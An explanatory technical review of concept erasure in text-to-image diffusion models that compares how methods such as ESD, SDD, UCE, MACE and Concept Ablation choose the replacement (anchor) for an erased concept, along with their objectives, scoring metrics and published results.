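# Choosing what an erased concept is replaced with in text-to-image models

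## How concept erasure works and where the replacement enters

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for changing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing one particular thing, such as an artist's style, a celebrity's face, a cartoon character, a class of object, or nudity. Text-to-image models turn written prompts into pictures. They learn from very large collections of captioned images gathered from the web, which include copyrighted, private and explicit material. To erase a concept, a developer alters some of the trained model's weights (the numbers set during training) and releases the altered model in place of the original.

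An older way to remove a concept is to delete the offending images from the training data and train again, but this is expensive and does not fully remove the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered data, still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Filtering the finished images avoids retraining, but anyone who has the code can switch the filter off. Concept erasure edits the model's weights, which is harder to undo because there is no separate part to remove. It also differs from machine unlearning, which tries to cancel the influence of particular training examples. Erasure targets the concept itself, whichever images the model learned it from (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Erasing Concepts,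 Steering Generations*).

An edited model still returns a picture for every prompt. If a developer erases "corgi" and a user types "a corgi on a beach", the model has to draw something in the corgi's place. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) had the user supply this replacement, which they called the anchor. Most later methods also choose a replacement, but papers still use conflicting terms for it. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use "target" for the replacement, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *SELECT*, use "target" for the concept to be erased.

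### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of this research, has three parts: a text encoder, a denoising network called a U-Net, and a decoder.

The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pretrained system that relates images to text. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning in its sentence. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" in the prompt "puppy on the grass" with the embedding of the marker that ends the prompt. They still got a puppy, because the other embeddings contained enough information about the missing word.

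The picture begins as random noise in a compressed grid called a latent. At each step, the U-Net receives the noisy latent and the prompt's embeddings and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The program subtracts some of the predicted noise and repeats the process, typically for 20 to 50 steps. The decoder then expands the final latent into pixels. To train the U-Net, trainers add a known amount of noise to images and adjust the network's weights until its predictions match the added noise.

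Words influence this process through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a clear account of them. Each layer holds two matrices that act on text. One multiplies a token's embedding to produce a "key", and the other multiplies the same embedding to produce a "value". The half-finished picture supplies "queries", one for each location. With Q, K and V for the stacked queries, keys and values, and m for the length of a key, the layer computes

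softmax(QKᵀ / √m) · V

At each location in the picture, a cross-attention layer compares the location's query with the keys of all the tokens and averages their values, weighted by how well each key matches. A word's key determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and its value determines what it contributes there. Because keys and values depend only on the prompt, not on the picture or the denoising step, changing the two matrices that produce them changes what a word looks like in every image whose prompt uses it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their key and value matrices make up 2.2 percent of the model's parameters.

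The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance. At each step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the user's prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the program combines them:

guided prediction = ε(∅) + α · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

Here ε is the predicted noise and α is a number greater than 1, often 7.5. The bracketed term is what the prompt adds to the prediction for an empty prompt, and α amplifies it. If an edit makes the prediction for "corgi" equal to the prediction for the empty prompt, the bracketed term becomes zero and the model behaves as if the user had typed nothing. Every image also depends on the empty-prompt prediction, so an edit that changes it can spoil pictures of any subject. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit constraint to keep that prediction from changing.

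### The objective and its two forms

Most erasure methods that use an anchor solve a version of one problem, which Zhang and colleagues write in general terms. Let f be the original model's response to a concept and f′ the edited model's. The method looks for the edit that minimizes

D(f′(c), f(a)) + λ · D(f′(R), f(R))

where c is the erased concept, a is the anchor, R is the retain set (the concepts whose outputs should stay as they were), and D measures how far apart two responses are. The first term pulls the model's response to "corgi" toward the original model's response to the anchor. The second term penalizes change elsewhere, and λ sets the balance.

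The anchor appears only in the first term, which concerns corgis, but both terms act on the same weights. A different anchor requires a different change to those weights, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice of anchor can therefore affect concepts that the erasure was not meant to change.

Methods differ in what they take as the "response". In output matching, it is the U-Net's noise prediction:

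‖ε′(c) − ε(a)‖² + ‖ε′(n) − ε(n)‖²

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes a second copy. Both receive the same noisy latent. The frozen copy predicts the noise for the anchor (e.g. "dog"), and the second copy predicts it for the concept being erased (e.g. "corgi"). Training adjusts the second copy's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two predictions. Bui and colleagues run 1,000 of these updates. Their objective also includes a neutral prompt whose output should not change, and they point out that earlier methods tended to use the same neutral prompt as the anchor.

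Concept Ablation, by Kumari and colleagues, and Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD) belong to this group. *All but One* (2023) describes SDD as mapping the erased concept to the empty prompt. Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), by Bui and colleagues, matches outputs to an anchor that it searches for during training.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues proposed, is a less tidy member. It trains the model toward

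ε(∅) − η · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

which is the guidance formula with its sign reversed. At η = 0 this would be a plain empty-prompt anchor. At the default of η = 1 the training goal lies on the far side of the empty prompt, away from the erased concept, at a point that corresponds to no prompt. ESD also comes in two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so that the erasure depends on the concept's name appearing in the prompt, which suits artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes the concept more globally, which suits nudity.

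The closed-form edit takes the keys and values as the response and needs no training. Orgad and colleagues introduced it to this field in a method called TIME, and for a different purpose: they wanted to change a model's default assumptions, so that "a pack of roses" would yield blue roses. In erasure the same formula moves "corgi" to its anchor. For an original matrix W and an edited matrix W′, it minimizes

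‖W′c − Wa‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

with c and a now standing for the embeddings of the erased concept and the anchor. The first term asks that the edited matrix turn the erased concept's embedding into the key (or value) that the original matrix produced for the anchor. The second discourages any large change to the matrix. An exact formula gives the minimum, so a computer can solve for every layer at once. TIME took about 0.4 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

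Researchers repeatedly use three methods built on this idea, either keeping the method fixed while they try different anchors or comparing a new method against it.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which replaces the blanket penalty on change with a penalty summed over a list of concepts to retain. This protects the listed concepts and lets the edit handle many erasures together. The anchor for an artist's name is a word such as "art", and the anchor for nudity is the empty prompt.

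MACE combines both kinds of technique. It first uses a closed-form edit to change the keys and values of the words around the erased phrase. In "photo of airplane", for example, the keys and values for "photo" and "of" become what they would have been in "photo of sky". MACE then trains a small add-on module for each concept to suppress attention to the phrase itself, and merges the modules with a second closed-form edit. The anchor affects only the first step, so changing it alters less of the erasure process in MACE than in UCE.

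SPEED keeps UCE's first term and turns the second into a hard constraint. It allows only matrix changes that leave the retain set's keys and values unchanged (those in the null space of the retained embeddings). A long and varied retain set permits few such changes, so SPEED first discards the retained concepts that the erasure would barely affect. Li and colleagues report erasing 100 celebrities in five seconds, compared with roughly half an hour for MACE.

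*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a more recent closed-form method, which *SELECT* uses as a third test bed alongside SPEED and MACE. The method starts from the same three lists (concepts to erase, an anchor for each, and concepts to retain), but it multiplies the matrix by a rotation-like transformation instead of adding a correction to it, as UCE and SPEED do.

### What "corgi" can become

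The formulas work with any embedding as the anchor and give no mathematical reason to prefer one over another. Most published anchors are one of four kinds.

| Kind of anchor | "Corgi" becomes | A published case |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | nothing | "nudity" to an empty prompt, in UCE |
| Superclass | dog | "Grumpy Cat" to "cat", by Kumari and colleagues |
| Sibling | dachshund | "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel", by Bui and colleagues |
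| Learned | a vector with no exact wording | a weighted mixture of vocabulary words, in AGE |

With an empty-prompt anchor, the developer doesn't choose a particular substitute. A superclass anchor is a broader category that contains the erased concept, so the concept may still appear. If "corgi" is replaced with "dog", for instance, the model may still return a corgi, because corgis are dogs. A sibling anchor is a different member of the same category. A learned anchor is found by optimization and is usually a point in embedding space. AGE, for instance, learns weights over a vocabulary and blends the corresponding embeddings, with a setting that limits the blend to a few main words.

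The table omits synonyms and unrelated concepts, which researchers have tried mostly for comparison. It also omits generic anchors, which are easy to confuse with superclasses. The "general" baseline in *SELECT* uses "a person" for celebrities and "art" for styles, and these can reasonably be called broader categories. For objects, however, it uses a word such as "sky" or "ground", so a result from redirecting corgi to "sky" isn't evidence about redirecting it to "dog".

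### How researchers score an erasure

An erasure can fail because the model can still generate the erased concept, or because it generates other concepts less well. No single number measures both failures, and the measures in use have quirks that affect how to interpret their results.

The most direct way to test erasure is to generate a few hundred images and classify them. Lu and colleagues set a pattern that others follow. They erase a class such as "airplane", generate 200 images from prompts that name it, and report the share that the classifier still labels as airplanes. They do the same with three synonyms of the erased class (for instance "aircraft") and with the nine other classes in their test. The share should be low for the erased class and its synonyms and high for the other classes. For celebrities, they use a face-recognition program called the GIPHY Celebrity Detector instead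 of the classifier.

The concepts chosen for the preservation test matter as much as the score. Testing on nine everyday object classes will not show whether erasing "corgi" has ruined "dachshund". Zhang and colleagues therefore score randomly chosen unrelated concepts and three to five neighbor concepts separately.

Lu and colleagues combine their three rates into a harmonic mean, which is low when any one of them is low. Suppose a method preserves every other concept and blocks 90 percent of synonym images, but removes the erased concept from only 10 percent of the images that name it. The ordinary average is 67 percent, but the harmonic mean is 25 percent.

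Bui and colleagues report the same kind of information as success rates. The erasing success rate, ESR-k, is the percentage of images from prompts for erased classes where the erased class is not among the classifier's top k predictions. The preserving success rate, PSR-k, is the percentage of images for retained classes where the correct class is among the top k. Higher is better for both, and ESR-5 is a stricter test of erasure than ESR-1.

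These rates should be compared with the unedited model's scores. On Bui and colleagues' ten object classes, Stable Diffusion has an ESR-1 of 22.0 percent and a PSR-1 of only 78.0 percent before any erasure, because the classifier's first guess is often wrong. With five guesses, the figures become 2.4 and 97.6 percent. Synonym tests have the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the unedited model with synonyms of "dog", the classifier recognized a dog in just 64 percent of the images, so a rate of 49 percent after an erasure is a drop of only 15 points.

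The CLIP score measures how well an image fits a piece of text by comparing their CLIP embeddings. It is the main measure for artists' styles, for which no dependable classifier exists. For prompts that name the erased concept, a low score suggests success, but Li and colleagues regard further reductions after the concept is gone as a sign of over-erasure, which tends to damage other concepts. For ordinary captions, usually from the MS-COCO collection of everyday photographs, a high score suggests that the model still follows instructions. However, it is weak evidence that concepts related to the erased one are intact. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) makes this objection and tests related concepts separately, for example by checking whether "camera" survives the erasure of "gun".

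The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images by the statistics of their visual features, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. Its meaning depends on which sets are compared. Lu and colleagues, like Bui and colleagues, compute it on MS-COCO as a measure of general image quality. Li and colleagues compare images from before and after the erasure, so their FID measures how far the model has drifted. The MS-COCO score can even improve with erasure. The original model scored 14.04, and MACE scored 13.42 after removing nudity. Lu and colleagues conclude that small changes in either direction mean little.

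FID and CLIP scores are hard to compare across papers. For the same unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MS-COCO captions, Lu and colleagues report a CLIP score of 31.34 and Li and colleagues report 26.53, a gap that would be a major result if it separated two methods in the same table.

Researchers usually test for nudity with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. They run it on images generated from the 4,703 prompts of the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) benchmark, many of which never mention nudity. Lu and colleagues count 743 detections for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 381 of these are armpits, bellies and feet, so the total is not a count of nude pictures. The result also depends on how confident the detector must be before a detection counts. Lu and colleagues set that threshold at 0.6, while Bui and colleagues report the percentage of images with any detection at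 several thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8.

### One model from 2022

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. The main experiments on MACE, SPEED, AGE and SELECT use it, and so does *Erasing with Precision* (2025), which compares many erasure methods under a common protocol. The shared model makes results easier to compare, but it is now old. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluations of training-based erasure concern models with a U-Net, while newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use transformers, and others, such as Infinity, build an image by predicting a sequence of tokens, without denoising.

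Erasure research has begun to cover newer models. Kumar and colleagues test their own method on those three systems. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) addresses erasure in flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models, and *Obliviate* (2026) applies an ESD-like training goal to token-predicting generators. Li and colleagues also show sample images from SPEED on two later versions of Stable Diffusion. The controlled comparisons between anchors cover a narrower range of models. Zhang and colleagues and Bui and colleagues both ran theirs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Bui and colleagues then repeated their analysis of the empty-prompt anchor on version 2.1, where the damage again fell mainly on concepts close to the erased one. Version 2.1 is still a U-Net model, so it remains unclear whether the pattern holds in a transformer.

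## The case for redirecting to an empty prompt

A developer who erases "corgi" can easily think of a replacement, but abstract concepts are harder to replace. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that it is unclear what should replace "violence" or "nudity". They redirect every unwanted concept to the empty prompt, so nobody has to find a substitute.

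Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, also use the empty prompt in their main experiments because they consider picking anchors by hand difficult and ambiguous. To compare their method with two that require a named anchor, they chose "dog" for Snoopy, "mouse" for Mickey, "sponge" for SpongeBob and "clothed" for nudity. For SpongeBob, "cartoon character" would have been just as reasonable as "sponge", but the two anchors would lead to very different pictures.

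Supporters also argue that an empty prompt comes closer to real removal because the developer adds no content of their own. Kim and colleagues say that redirecting "Grumpy Cat" to "cat", by contrast, replaces the erased concept with a similar, broader one.

### Matching the empty prompt

Kim and colleagues' method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), is output matching with the empty prompt as the anchor. For an erased concept c, it minimizes

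‖ε′(c) − sg[ε′(∅)]‖²

where the model in training makes both predictions, with no frozen original to copy from. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the second prediction as a fixed value. Without it, training could also close the gap by making the empty-prompt prediction more like the one for nudity, which would affect every image.

SDD also keeps a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average. After each update, each weight in this copy becomes 99.9 percent of its old value plus 0.1 percent of the matching weight in the model being trained. The averaged copy generates the half-finished pictures used for training, with the erased concept as the prompt, so the method needs no outside images. After about 1,500 updates, the developer releases the averaged copy.

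The averaging is meant to limit forgetting. When Kim and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and used the prompt "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh", the model being trained drifted to producing photorealistic images. The averaged copy still produced paintings of sunflowers, but not in his style.

### Going past the empty prompt

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) starts from the same place but aims further away from the erased concept. Gandikota and colleagues derive its training goal from a statement about probabilities. They want a new model that draws an image x with probability

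P′(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

Here P(x) is how likely the original model is to generate image x without a prompt, and P(c|x) is the probability that x shows the erased concept. Dividing by P(c|x) makes an image less likely the more it looks like the concept, and the exponent η sets the strength of this penalty.

Bayes' rule turns P(c|x) into P(x|c)·P(c)/P(x). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x removes P(c), which doesn't depend on the image, and leaves

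∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x)]

A diffusion model's noise predictions stand in for these gradients, up to a scaling factor. The training goal is therefore

ε(x) − η[ε(x,c) − ε(x)]

where x is now the noisy latent. The frozen original model makes both predictions, ε(x) for an empty prompt and ε(x,c) for one that names the erased concept. Gandikota and colleagues amplified the difference between them tenfold and decoded it into pictures, which showed the concept's style and features. The formula subtracts this difference, scaled by η.

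During generation, guidance amplifies the push away from the concept. Suppose training succeeds completely and leaves the empty-prompt prediction unchanged. For a prompt that names only the erased concept, the guided prediction becomes

ε(x) − αη[ε(x,c) − ε(x)]

where α is the guidance strength. At η = 1, the edited model steers away from corgis exactly as strongly as the original model steered toward them. Under SDD the same calculation leaves only ε(x), with no steering in either direction.

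Gandikota and colleagues measured how stronger erasure affects other concepts by erasing nudity at three values of η and testing each model on ten unrelated object classes. At η = 1, the erasure removed 83 percent of nudity cases and reduced classification accuracy on the objects by 7 percent. At η = 3 the figures were 88 and 14 percent, and at η = 10 they were 92 and 34 percent. Raising η from 3 to 10 removed slightly more nudity but more than doubled the loss in accuracy.

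ESD remains a common starting point. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) keep its training goal, but also apply it to synonyms of the erased concept and penalize changes to a list of retained concepts. They use "anchor" differently, to mean the whole pushed-away prediction. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD at η = 1 as a baseline.

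### Destination and push are separate choices

ESD combines two decisions: where to send the erased concept, and how hard to push away from it. Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *UnHype*, use a training goal that separates them:

ε(m) − γ[ε(c) − ε(m)]

The destination m can be any prompt, and γ plays the role of η. Wójcik and colleagues adapted the formula from *UnGuide* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025), and Lyu and colleagues used an equivalent one in 2023. Several methods are special cases of the formula.

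| Method | Destination m | Push γ |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | empty prompt | 0 |
| ESD | empty prompt | 1 by default |
| Lyu and colleagues | empty prompt in the main experiments | 1, or 3 for nudity |
| Concept Ablation | a named concept, usually broader | 0 |
| UnHype | a named concept, such as "a forest" for "a cat" | adjustable |

An argument for the empty prompt therefore doesn't support pushing past it, and a developer who prefers a named anchor can still add a push. Wójcik and colleagues use named anchors, which did better than an empty prompt in their own test.

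The two settings interact because γ multiplies the distance between c and m. If the predictions were points on a line, with "corgi" at 10, "dog" at 7 and the empty prompt at 0, then γ = 1 would put the training goal at 4 when the destination is "dog" and at −10 when it is the empty prompt. The same γ pushes the goal 3 past the destination in one case and 10 in the other. A value that works for an empty prompt may therefore be too weak for a close anchor.

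### What the push appears to add

In *AdvAnchor*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared SDD and ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased nine artists' styles and nine object classes, one at a time, and generated 250 images per concept. They then used a classifier to check whether the erased concept still appeared and whether the other concepts had been preserved. The figures below are averages, in percent.

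| Images recognized as the named concept | Original model | SDD | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased style | 99.2 | 14.2 | 2.8 |
| Retained styles | 99.2 | 93.6 | 87.1 |
| Erased object | 90.5 | 20.0 | 5.9 |
| Retained objects | 90.5 | 83.4 | 81.0 |

ESD erases more and preserves less in both categories. The tradeoff looks better for objects, where ESD removes 14 points more of the erased class and loses about 2 points on other classes. For styles, it removes 11 points more and loses 6.5.

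But the average for erased styles is misleading because one artist skews it. After SDD erased Kilian Eng's style, the classifier still recognized it in 96.4 percent of images, compared with 18.0 percent after ESD. Without that artist, SDD does nearly as well as ESD, with averages of about 3.9 and 0.9 percent. The results for objects depend less on a single case. SDD leaves 40 percent of golf balls and 42 percent of garbage trucks recognizable, while ESD leaves 3.2 and 18.8 percent.

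The damage to retained styles also varies with the erased artist. ESD does much more damage than SDD when the erased artist is Picasso (71.4 percent of retained-style images recognized, against 90.4 for SDD) or Cezanne (73.7 against 87.8). For Kelly McKernan, a contemporary illustrator, the two methods are within a percentage point of each other.

SDD and ESD both redirect to the empty prompt and change the cross-attention layers, so neither choice explains the gap between them. But the push away from the concept may not be the only cause, because the methods differ in other ways. SDD averages its weights over time, which by itself could make an erasure weaker and gentler. It also matches a prediction that can shift during training, while ESD's target comes from a frozen model. Their published training schedules also differ, with 1,500 updates for SDD and 1,000 for ESD. Isolating the push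 would require varying γ from 0 upward in one method and changing nothing else. Gandikota and colleagues' experiment comes close, but it starts at γ = 1. Comparing SDD with ESD also doesn't test pushing away from a concept toward a named anchor.

Kim and colleagues' results support redirecting to an empty prompt, as their method SDD does. They erased "nudity" and generated 5,000 images from prompts such as "Japan body", covering 50 countries. A detector found nudity in 74.2 percent of the original model's images, 14.3 percent of those from the cross-attention version of ESD with η = 3, and 1.7 percent of those from SDD. The ESD version that Gandikota and colleagues recommend for nudity did worse, with nudity in 43.3 percent of its images. Longer training doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Kim and colleagues saw little change in ESD's images even after 2,000 updates.

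Kim and colleagues argue that ESD relies too heavily on the guidance direction it reverses. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) offers a similar but speculative explanation, and notes that methods that apply negative guidance during generation also struggle to remove nudity. The prompts may also matter. Zhao and colleagues' prompts name the erased style, whereas "Japan body" doesn't mention nudity, so Kim and colleagues were also testing whether the erasure extends to prompts that don't name the concept.

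In both studies, however, the method that erased more also changed other images more. In Kim and colleagues' test, SDD erased more than ESD, and its images for ordinary captions differed more from the original model's (0.180 against 0.159 on a scale of perceptual difference). The push may be only one of several ways to adjust the trade-off between erasing a concept and leaving other images unchanged.

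### Why an empty prompt is not neutral

An empty prompt names no replacement for the erased concept, but the model still draws something in its place. Text-to-image models learn what to predict without a prompt because trainers leave out the caption in a fraction of training steps. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) found that leaving it out 10 or 20 percent of the time worked about equally well, and that 50 percent was worse. Models trained this way can generate images without a prompt, and Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* that the images Stable Diffusion generates this way are plausible.

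An empty prompt produces pictures from the whole range of images the model learned, including images of the erased concept. In ESD's derivation, setting η = 0 removes the penalty on the concept, so P′(x) equals the original distribution P(x). This hardly matters for a rare concept, but it could matter for one that is common in the training data.

SDD and ESD both train on latents that a model began to denoise with the erased concept in the prompt. If a corgi is already visible in the noise, the empty-prompt prediction may continue to refine it. Gandikota and colleagues similarly observed that some of the U-Net's layers contribute to a car's features whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". This is a reason to push the prediction away from the concept as well as redirect it to the empty prompt.

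The replacement can also appear in images for other prompts. Lyu and colleagues used ESD to erase 20 Disney characters one after another, and the model began to produce similar, nearly empty backgrounds for concepts it was supposed to keep. Kim and colleagues saw geometric patterns and single-color backgrounds when they continued training after the concept was gone, mostly in the copy of the model without averaging. *All but One* reports that ESD tends to turn erased concepts into unrelated ones, and that both ESD and SDD distort image layouts before they erase the concept well.

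Guidance is the other reason for caution, because it uses the empty-prompt prediction as the baseline for every image. An empty prompt passes through the same cross-attention matrices as any other, so an edit meant for "nudity" can shift that baseline. SDD's stop-gradient keeps training from directly pushing the baseline toward the erased concept, but the baseline can still change as the weights are updated.

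Phunyaphibarn and colleagues show how much the baseline, a model's prediction without a prompt, can matter. They tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned for different purposes, including Zero-1-to-3, which takes a photograph of an object and generates a view of it from a new angle. Fine-tuning had damaged its baseline predictions. Replacing only those predictions with Stable Diffusion 1.4's, without any retraining, reduced the perceptual error of the new views from 0.182 to 0.163. None of the models tested had undergone concept erasure, but erasure by fine-tuning risks the same damage.

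Developers can protect the baseline in at least two ways. Zhao and colleagues penalize any change in the empty-prompt prediction. Wójcik and colleagues apply their edit only when the model processes the user's prompt, and use the original weights for the empty one. This requires keeping the original weights available, so it suits a hosted service better than a model released for download. It also doesn't carry over to Flux, which often has guidance built into a single prediction and so has no separate empty-prompt pass to protect. For Flux, Wójcik and colleagues apply the edit throughout generation.

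## The case for redirecting to a broader category

The case for a superclass anchor starts with the idea that an edited model should keep everything in a request except the erased concept. A request for Grumpy Cat, the frowning internet cat, is also a request for a cat. If the model may no longer draw that cat, most users would rather get another cat than an arbitrary picture. Kumari and colleagues therefore ask for an anchor that contains the erased concept or resembles it. In their example, "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" should still produce a painting of olive trees after the style is erased.

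They also applied the principle to a forbidden combination, "kids with guns". The anchor was a set of prompts about kids, and extra training on pictures of kids and of guns helped the model keep its ability to draw each subject separately. After the edit, images for "kids with guns" matched the word "kids" almost as well as before (their CLIP score went from 0.63 to 0.62), while their score for "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

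### How Concept Ablation works

Kumari and colleagues' Concept Ablation trains on an anchor prompt, an image the original model generated from it, and a version of the prompt that names the erased concept. For Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 captions containing the word "cat", generated 1,000 images from them, and then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each caption. For an artist's style, they collected captions that CLIP places close to the word "painting" and added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh". In both cases, the image matches everything in the edited prompt except the name of the erased concept.

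The goal is for the edited model to generate the same distribution of images for the erased prompt c* as the original model generates for the anchor prompt c. Kumari and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each denoising step, the model samples the next latent from a bell curve with a fixed width and a center that depends on the predicted noise. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is proportional to the squared distance between their centers. Matching the two image distributions therefore means matching the noise predictions, which is output matching.

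This leads to the "model-based" loss:

‖sg[ε′(x, c)] − ε′(x, c*)‖

Here x is an anchor image with noise added, and sg again means that training treats the first prediction as fixed. In the derivation, a frozen copy of the original model makes that first prediction. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues instead use the network being trained, assuming that its response to the anchor hardly changes.

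They also tried a "noise-based" loss:

‖ε − ε′(x, c*)‖

where ε is the noise that the program actually added to the image. This is ordinary diffusion training on deliberately mislabeled data: the model sees a random cat with a caption that calls it Grumpy Cat.

The model-based version learned faster (100 training steps, compared with 200 for the noise-based version) and preserved related concepts at least as well. The difference was clearest for Nemo, the cartoon fish, which was redirected to "fish". Garg and Tiwari (2024) repeated the comparison on Grumpy Cat and Van Gogh in *Unmasking the Veil* and also found the noise-based version slower and sometimes less effective. This is probably because no model can recover the added noise exactly from a noisy picture, so each noise-based update includes a random error that averages out only over many steps. The model's own prediction for the anchor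 is already close to that average, so it gives a steadier training signal.

Both versions can also include regularization on the anchor, which is normal training on correctly labeled pairs, such as a picture of a cat with the caption "cat". Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", an edit to the phrase can easily change what the model generates for the word too. The regularization matters even more in the model-based version, where the anchor prediction comes from a network whose weights are changing.

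Erasing a concept took about five minutes and changed general image quality little. The average FID on MS-COCO captions rose from 16.35 to 16.99. But erasing Van Gogh sometimes made Monet's style worse, and a prompt with the title "starry night" still produced the famous painting. Training on noisy images of the erased concept instead of noisy anchor images did remove famous paintings. This method worked slightly better for styles and slightly worse for characters and objects.

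Kumari and colleagues tested the choice of anchor on one concept. They redirected Grumpy Cat to "British Shorthair cat" and to "Felidae", the biological family that also includes lions, and concluded that both worked well. This result suggests that the method tolerates different anchors, but it isn't evidence that a superclass works better, because British Shorthair is a sibling anchor. British Shorthair is also one of the four breeds that they normally used to check for collateral damage. Grumpy Cat is an easy case, since a model prompted with "cat" will rarely draw that one animal.

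### Selective Amnesia and its surrogates

Heng and Soh (2023) took a different approach to replacement in *Selective Amnesia*. They adapted methods from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones, to make a model forget deliberately.

Diffusion models provide only a lower bound on the probability they assign to an image, so training can't directly lower the probability of images of the erased concept. It can lower the bound, but that doesn't guarantee that the probability itself falls. When Heng and Soh tried this to erase zeros from a small model of handwritten digits, the model still drew zeros, and its other digits got worse.

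They instead train the model to draw something else when it receives the erased prompt. They call the replacement images a surrogate distribution, q. If p is the distribution of images of the erased concept, they prove that a model that learns the surrogate perfectly assigns those images a lower average log-likelihood than before, and that the drop equals

D_KL(p ‖ q)

The more the surrogate differs from the erased concept, the more the model forgets.

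The full training objective, which the method maximizes, is

E_q[log P(x|c)] − λ Σ (F_i / 2)(θ_i − θ_i*)² + E_r[log P(x|n)]

The first term rewards the model for drawing the surrogate when the prompt names the erased concept c. The second penalizes changes to each weight θ_i from its original value θ_i*, and the penalty is larger for weights that strongly affect the model's output, as measured by F_i. The third keeps training the model on other concepts n, using images r that the original model generated in advance. In practice, the lower bound replaces both log-likelihoods, which is safe here because raising the bound pushes the likelihood up.

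For the digits, Heng and Soh used random pixels as the surrogate, a natural choice if all that matters is distance. For Brad Pitt, they used 1,000 images of "a middle aged man" so that prompts with his name would still produce pictures of people. In a separate demonstration, they replaced him with a clown. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the middle-aged man, who was chosen because he suits the rest of the prompt.

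They then generated 1,000 images for Pitt and 1,000 for Angelina Jolie, whose surrogate was "a middle aged woman", and ran the GIPHY Celebrity Detector on them. The likeness score is the average probability that a detected face belongs to the erased person.

| | Pitt: images with no face | Pitt: likeness | Jolie: images with no face | Jolie: likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.4% | 0.606 | 11.7% | 0.738 |
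| ESD-x | 34.7% | 0.020 | 32.6% | 0.034 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.8% | 0.075 | 4.4% | 0.077 |

ESD-x, the cross-attention version of ESD, removed more of the likeness than Selective Amnesia, but about a third of its images had no detectable face. Selective Amnesia's images nearly always showed a person. Most of the likeness that remained in them came from a few high-scoring images, and Heng and Soh judged that perhaps one of the five highest-scoring Pitt images could pass for him. The comparison fits the case for a broader category, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor, because ESD also pushes the model away from the erased concept and the two methods train differently.

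### Still the usual choice in 2026

*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong et al., 2026) describes the standard setup as redirecting the erased concept to a generic one supplied by the user. The paper uses "person" for celebrities, "a painting in the style of an artist" for styles and "dressed person" for nudity. It replaces Mickey Mouse with "cartoon", a MacBook with "laptop" and R2D2 with "robot".

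They also point out that the choice is subjective. "Barack Obama" could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", and each keeps a different part of the request. The principle of keeping everything except the forbidden part doesn't identify a single anchor, because someone still has to decide which facts about Obama count as forbidden.

Their method also gives the anchor a looser role than Concept Ablation does. It works on the keys and values in cross-attention and measures how similar two of them are by cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and not their lengths. A "push" loss applies until the erased concept's new key or value is different enough from its old one. A "pull" loss applies only if

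(new similarity to the anchor) / (original similarity to the anchor) < 0.40

The erased concept only has to keep 40 percent of its original similarity to the anchor, rather than match it. Chatthee and colleagues chose this threshold after testing values from 0 to 1 on a separate group of celebrities. Across 50 celebrities, the average original similarity to the generic anchor "person" was 0.48, so an average celebrity needs to keep a similarity of only about 0.19. That is lower than the same celebrities' average similarity to randomly chosen object classes, which was 0.37. At this setting, the anchor limits how far the concept can drift but doesn't determine where it ends up.

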